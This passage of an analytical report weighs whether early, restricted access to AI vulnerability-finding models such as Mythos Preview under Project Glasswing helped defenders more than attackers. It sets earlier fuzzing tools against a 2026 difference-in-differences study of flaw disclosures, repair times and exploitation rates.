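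The mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. The search that found it and several other flaws took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit. Years of fuzzing had protected FFmpeg against attackers who used fuzzers, but attackers with a stronger tool could still find flaws in it.

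### syzbot, which reports in public

Google also runs syzbot, which has been fuzzing the Linux kernel continuously since 2017. It posts each crash on a public website and on developers' mailing lists rather than reporting it privately. The posts often appear before anyone has written a fix, and they often include a small program that reproduces the crash. An attacker who reads the lists learns of a flaw at the same time as the developers who have to fix it. Still, kernel developers have fixed thousands of bugs from these reports.

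Attackers later used at least one flaw that had appeared there. In November 2017 Google's kernel fuzzer found the flaw in Binder, the part of Android's Linux kernel that lets apps pass messages to each other. Linux developers fixed it in February 2018, but Android's monthly security updates did not include the fix, so phones already on sale, including Google's own Pixel 2, remained vulnerable. In autumn 2019 Project Zero reported evidence that somebody was using the flaw to attack Android users, and Google patched its phones that October.

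Nobody has shown how the attackers learned of the flaw. They could have read the fuzzer's report, studied the fix or found the flaw themselves. Keeping the report private could have helped only during the roughly three months developers took to fix Linux. The fix took another 20 months to reach the phones, and throughout that time attackers could read the repaired code.

### Secrecy, funding and automatic reports

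The six tools differ in what they searched and how their makers counted results, so the table can't rank them.

| Tool | Who had a head start | How long | What defenders gained | Known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATAN | Response teams, with the tool | A few weeks | Unclear; most prominent sites still had weaknesses in 1996 | No large wave in reported incidents |
| SAGE | Microsoft, with the tool | Years | A third of the file-fuzzing bugs found in Windows 7 | Unknown |
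| Coverity's scans | Maintainers, with the findings | Until somebody else found the defect | More than 8,500 defects removed by 2008 | Unknown |
| AFL | Nobody | None | Many flaws found, but no full count | Some, but no count |
| OSS-Fuzz | Maintainers, with the findings | Usually up to 90 days | More than 10,000 vulnerabilities fixed by 2023 | Unknown |
| syzbot | Nobody | None | Thousands of kernel bugs fixed | At least one flaw, mostly after the fix |

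Exclusive use of a tool can't explain most of these gains, because only Microsoft had a tool to itself for long. Attackers had been free to use AFL for three years when Google started OSS-Fuzz, and they could still use it afterwards. Google added computing power, a team to run the tool, reports that went straight to the right developers, and automatic checks of their repairs, all of which helped defenders even though AFL was public.

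Google also keeps OSS-Fuzz reports private at first. But syzbot's reports on the Linux kernel are public, and developers fix thousands of those too, so steady searching and automatic reports can evidently produce many repairs without secrecy. Secrecy might still have prevented attacks while developers were making repairs, but no one has compared attacks on flaws that a tool reported privately with attacks on similar flaws that it reported publicly. The Linux kernel also has unusually many paid developers, and publicly reported flaws in a small library might remain unfixed.

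SATAN had neither steady funding nor anyone responsible for acting on its results, and most prominent sites still had weaknesses 20 months later. That fits the explanation, although SATAN's users faced a harder problem because thousands of administrators each had to correct their own machines, whereas one programmer can repair a library for everyone who uses it.

None of the six cases had a control group. Coverity's projects might have improved anyway as they matured, and the ones that used the scans most may have been the best run to begin with. Attackers' gains are also much harder to see than defenders', because companies publicize the defects they fix, while an intelligence service that finds flaws with a tool like AFL keeps them secret. The record therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Carlini and colleagues make: defenders gained a great deal when the people responsible for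 the code, or someone working for them, searched it continuously and fixed the flaws they found. It is plausible that attackers gained less from the same tools, but nobody has measured this.

The better fuzzers also held attackers back because they needed skilled users, a barrier that Mythos-class models lower. Someone had to connect AFL to the right part of a program, and SAGE relied on Microsoft's own system for recording every instruction a program carried out. Anthropic's engineers needed no such skills to get an exploit from Mythos Preview.

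The older tools also mostly stopped at finding the flaw. Venema and Farmer had tools for breaking in but chose not to include them in SATAN. A fuzzer's crash is often all a developer needs to start on the repair, while an attacker still has to build an exploit, so defenders had some extra time with AFL even though everyone received it on the same day. A model that also writes the exploit removes most of that extra time, and early access is one way to restore it. Early access could therefore matter more for these models than it did for fuzzers, even if steady funding explains most of what defenders gained from the earlier tools.

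## What Project Glasswing changed for members, outsiders and attackers

Unlike the earlier tools, Project Glasswing has something close to a control group, because Anthropic's existing ban on Chinese-owned companies kept some firms out. In November 2026, Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared 13 member firms with 267 Chinese firms that could not have joined. The members were the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The Chinese firms ranged from Huawei and Lenovo to router makers such as Tenda and TOTOLINK.

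Mosk worked from public records, which list each disclosed flaw, the company whose product it affects and often the person who found it. Two catalogues of known attacks show whether anyone exploited a flaw. The records leave out flaws that companies have found but not yet published, and they don't show whether users installed the fixes.

### How many more flaws members disclosed

Disclosures were rising across the industry in 2026, so comparing only members' counts before and after access would overstate the effect of Mythos Preview. Mosk therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among the comparison firms from the change among members over the same months and treats the remainder as the effect of access. This works only if disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the model.

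The averages give a rough idea of the calculation. The average member disclosed about 29 flaws a month in the half-year before it got access and 116 a month from then until September 2026, four times as many. The Chinese firms' combined total rose 23%, from 157 a month to 193. If members' disclosures had also grown by 23%, each member would have disclosed about 36 flaws a month. The actual average of 116 was a little over three times that.

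Google and Microsoft dominate these averages because of their size, so Mosk's main estimate gives each firm's growth equal weight. It puts the effect of access at about 120%, or roughly 470 extra flaws a month across the 13 firms. With so few members, the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 229%. The result doesn't depend on any single member. Leaving out Google lowers the estimate to about 100%, and leaving out the Linux Foundation raises it to about 139%. When Mosk tested a false launch date a year earlier, the effect disappeared.

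Mosk also compared members with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several American banks. In this comparison, access raised disclosures by only about 40%. The result is weakly significant: if access had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. (A second test, designed for small numbers of firms, puts the chance at 3%.)

Most of the difference between 120% and 40% probably comes from the months covered. Mosk had to end the second comparison in May because some of the 26 firms may have joined Glasswing in June. In their first two months of access, members pulled ahead of the Chinese firms by only about 27% and 68%, measured from two months before access. The gap became much wider over the summer. Some of the 26 may also have been among the 40 or more unnamed organisations that got the model in April, which would make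 the 40% too low.

The figures for individual firms vary a great deal:

| Firm | Status at launch | Flaws a month, Jan 2024–Mar 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | Jun–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Member | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | Member | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| IBM | Joined in May | 48 | 49 | 244 |
| Apple | Member | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | Member | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Not a named member | 28 | 67 | 719 |
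| Adobe | Not a named member | 64 | 53 | 144 |
| Intel | Not a named member | 26 | 13 | 18 |
| TOTOLINK | Barred | 23 | 72 | 41 |
| Huawei | Barred | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Google and Microsoft accounted for about 70% of the increase in the members' combined total of disclosed flaws between the first period and the last. The Linux Foundation's total hardly changed, and JPMorganChase, a bank rather than a software maker, disclosed no flaws. Oracle's total grew 26-fold, more than that of any member counted here. Oracle may have joined in June or been one of the unnamed organisations in April, or it may have used other tools.

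### Whether Mythos Preview caused the increase

Anthropic picked members for their importance, and these companies have large security teams that might have quickly put any new AI model to use. Mosk found no sign that members were steadily pulling ahead before they got access. But that doesn't rule out a sudden response to other models released in early 2026, and the Chinese firms also lacked any of those models that were American.

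One such model was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February. When Mosk adjusted for members' access to it, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from 120% to about 63%. This adjustment probably removes too much of the effect, because it attributes the rise in partners' disclosures in March to Opus 4.6, although many partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

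Members could also use OpenAI's models, and Google had its own flaw-finding agent, Big Sleep. The Chinese firms had Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. So the 120% is best read as the advantage of having the best American tools, including Mythos Preview, over the best Chinese ones. By summer, it may also include members' gains from newer models and several months of practice.

China's disclosure rules could also have distorted the comparison. Since 2021, vendors there have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and nobody may share the details with foreign organisations other than the vendor. If officials had tightened these rules after April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the members' growth would have looked larger by comparison. But Mosk found that Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, 62 a month compared with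 46 before, and that the number of independent researchers credited on Chinese products rose from 50 a month to 57. These counts would not include any flaws that Chinese authorities kept out of every public database.

The Chinese firms are also much smaller. Most are little-known vendors, and on average they disclosed fewer than one flaw a month each. When Mosk kept only the 27 best-known ones, the estimated increase was about 90%. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but the estimate remained positive against every comparison group Mosk tried.

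### What kinds of flaws, and who found them

Disclosures rose most for high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, reaching about two and a half times their previous level. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a password roughly doubled.

Members also found flaws other than the memory errors that dominated Anthropic's early searches. The number of memory errors they found rose by about 90%, and the number of other flaws by about 116%. They found roughly twice as many mistakes that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file. This suggests that the model, or the people using it, could work out what a program was supposed to do.

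Members do not appear to have been clearing out old reports instead of finding new flaws. A vendor usually reserves a CVE number when it confirms a flaw and publishes it later. A release of old reports would have lengthened the median wait between reservation and publication, but that wait fell from 75 days to 22. The number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change. The wait doesn't measure repair time, because some vendors may reserve a number only when the fix is ready.

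Flaws found by members' own teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. This is the strongest evidence that access mattered, because those teams had the model. But a few large firms must account for most of this eightfold rise, because the increase is only about 80% when each firm's growth counts equally.

Outsiders' reports on members' products rose even more, from about 18 a month per firm to 54, an increase of 36 compared with 28 for the internal teams. The records don't identify a finder for the rest of the increase. Most of the extra outside reports came from people with no credited flaws in 2024. These people did not have Mythos Preview through Glasswing, so public models or a general rush to look for bugs probably explains much of the rise. That supports the sceptics' point that outsiders could already find many of the flaws in members' code.

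### How quickly vendors fixed them

Mosk checked whether the extra work had slowed repairs, using 658 flaws reported to vendors through the Zero Day Initiative. The security company Trend Micro runs this programme, which passes on researchers' findings and records the date, so Mosk could measure the time to a fix. Relative to other vendors, members fixed these flaws no more slowly than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package other people's software for users, also kept their usual pace, taking a median of one day to fix a flaw after its publication.

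These results cover only flaws that somebody has fixed and published, so they leave out those still waiting in a queue, which could be long. The 13 firms published roughly 8,900 flaws between April and September, while Anthropic's partner survey counted at least 129,000 by July. The two figures cover different companies, and many of the 129,000 may never get a CVE number because they were in online services or unreleased code. Still, Mosk's data probably cover only a small part of what the members found.

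Members also normally fixed flaws slowly, given how short their lead was. Before they had the model, they fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days, and a typical repair took about 110 days. At that pace, a flaw reported in mid-May would still have been unfixed when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August.

### Outside researchers moved to other code

Independent researchers earn money and reputation by reporting flaws to companies, so a company that finds its own flaws first leaves them fewer to report. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, compared with researchers who had not worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other vendors outside China. They were as likely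 as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they didn't give up the work.

For most of them, the loss was small in absolute terms. The 981 researchers who had mainly searched members' code each reported about one fewer flaw there every two years. Part of the decline may have begun earlier, because the number of flaws they reported in members' code was already falling slowly during 2025.

Mosk attributes the move to competition from members' AI-assisted teams, but newcomers may also have caused it. The number of flaws in members' code that only newcomers found quadrupled, so experienced researchers were also competing with many more outsiders, some of them probably using public AI models. The data can't separate these two kinds of competition.

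Either way, the move spread some of the benefit to vendors outside the programme, which got more attention from experienced researchers without having to pay or qualify for Mythos Preview. It is unclear whether the researchers are better or worse off, because Mosk counted credited flaws, not bounty payments or hours of work. A researcher who finds more flaws in products that pay less could still lose income.

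### A smaller share of flaws exploited, but no fewer attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of members' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in zero-days. The number of members' flaws that attackers exploited within three months of disclosure did not measurably change, staying at about 6.5 a month. The fall in the share therefore does not show that early access prevented attacks.

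The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall simply because companies disclose more flaws. Suppose companies disclose 1,000 flaws in a month and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. With a new AI model, the companies find, fix and disclose another 2,000 flaws that no attacker knew about. Attackers still exploit the same 14, but the share is now 14 out of 3,000, or just under 0.5%. It has fallen by two thirds, even though the same victims are still attacked.

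The share of zero-days also falls because of how the flaws are found. Companies often learn of a zero-day when someone notices an attack, but flaws found by searching code have usually never been used in one. Adding thousands of flaws found this way therefore lowers the share almost automatically. Mosk makes this point and doesn't claim that access prevented attacks.

But access may still have prevented attacks. The estimate for flaws exploited within three months is compatible with anything from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%. For flaws exploited within one month, the range is wider, from a fall of 54% to a rise of 164%. Both estimates compare members with the 26 large firms and include only flaws published by the end of May. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in those months, so fixing other flaws could not yet have affected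 them.

The Chinese firms are a poor comparison for attacks because only eight of their flaws were exploited within three months of disclosure in Mosk's main period, compared with 59 of the members'. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also typically appears 175 days after disclosure, while for members it typically appears on the day of disclosure. Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive rather than established.

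The evidence is firmer that attackers did not rush to use the extra flaws. These flaws scored as high as earlier ones on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance of an attack on each CVE. Demonstration exploits for members' flaws also became about two thirds more common, relative to those for the 26 large firms' flaws. Attacks did not keep pace, as Mosk would expect if attackers have limited time and choose only the most profitable targets.

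Rescorla objects that publishing a fix exposes users to *C*pub, the damage from public attacks. The extra disclosures seem to have caused little of this damage so far. But if attackers already have more flaws than they can use, as Saxe argues, removing some of the spare ones also prevents few attacks.

### Disclosures and attacks across the industry

The increase in disclosures went well beyond Glasswing's named members. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), published on 2 July, counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws from notable organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the launch. In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 for June and about 2,500 for July. July's total was about five times the pre-launch record, which Epoch AI had revised from 440 to 490 because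 severity ratings change after publication.

The 21 organisations in that count include Oracle, Adobe, Samsung and Mozilla as well as the large Glasswing members. Epoch AI attributes some of the rise to better tools and possibly some to greater interest in looking for bugs. Its count has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of early access from the effect of either.

Attacks also increased in 2026, but by how much depends on who counted:

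- Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, using VulnCheck's records.
- Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) found 215 in the same six months.
- KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November to the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency.

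| Count | Period in 2026 | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | January–June | Previous six months | +10% |
| Recorded Future | January–June | Same months of 2025 | +34% |
| KBY Technologies | 1 January–27 November | Same period of 2025 | +45% |

Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months. At that rate, the full-year total would be about 212, two thirds more than in 2025. The organisations' figures differ partly because they see different attacks and set different standards of proof. All of them found more exploited flaws than before, but the number of flaws disclosed generally grew faster.

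Garrity's report shows this most clearly. Exploited flaws rose by 10%, while published CVEs rose by 45%. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in the first halves of 2024 and 2025. The industry as a whole thus shows the same dilution as Glasswing's members. Of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, 14 (1.3%) had been exploited, close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity, a persistent critic of Anthropic's figures, still concluded that giving defenders better models was more likely to help them than attackers.

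Flaws found by AI can be very useful to attackers once they are public. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the AI-discovered flaws in Google's study could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Hacktron AI's agent found one of them in BeyondTrust software early in 2026. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within a week. Finding the flaw first did not protect customers who had not yet installed the fix.

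CISA added exploited flaws to its catalogue at a faster rate in the autumn. It added 172 from January to July, slightly more than the 152 in the same months of 2025. From August to 27 November it added 152, compared with 72 a year earlier. The monthly totals in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV additions by month* add up to only 83 for August to November 2024, so the jump isn't explained by an unusually low count in 2025.

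This jump came at about the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, as one would expect if the end of the lead had helped attackers. But the monthly number of disclosures had also doubled since January, so attackers had many more published flaws to choose from. CISA records the date it added a flaw, which may be long after the first attack, and doesn't record whether the attacker used AI.

Members did only slightly better than other vendors in this catalogue. Microsoft, Cisco, Google and Apple together had 83 additions by 27 November, up 41% from 59 in the same period of 2025, while additions for all other vendors rose 46%. Most of the members' increase came from Cisco, which went from 7 to 22, while additions for the other three rose 17% combined. The comparison is crude because it includes three months before the launch and attackers choose targets for many reasons, but it extends beyond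 the period in which Mosk could measure attacks.

### Who gained

Large software makers with many engineers gained most from early access, because they could repair their own code. Their customers gained only if they installed the updates quickly. The security firm Rapid7 found that most exploitation in the third quarter began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Recorded Future put the figure at 38% for the first half of the year, including flaws exploited before disclosure.

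People who use products from excluded vendors gained much less. Attackers eventually exploited 1.6% of the Chinese firms' flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, about the same share as for other vendors outside Glasswing. Many of the exploited flaws were in routers and cameras, which attackers take over in large numbers and use to attack other people. They can therefore use an unpatched Chinese router to harm someone in a country whose own software companies all had Mythos Preview. Outside researchers may have helped a little. They received credit for 142 flaws a month in Chinese products after the launch, up from 113, although this number had been rising since early 2025.

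It will take a long time to learn whether early access prevented attacks. Members had only about four zero-days a month before the launch, or 24 in six months. If the programme cut that by a quarter, there would be 18, but random variation alone often moves a count of 24 by five or more. Over two years, the same cut would reduce 96 zero-days to 72, which would be much harder to attribute to chance, but attackers will have had comparable models for most of that period. Totals for the whole industry are no easier to interpret, because they varied even before Glasswing existed. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.
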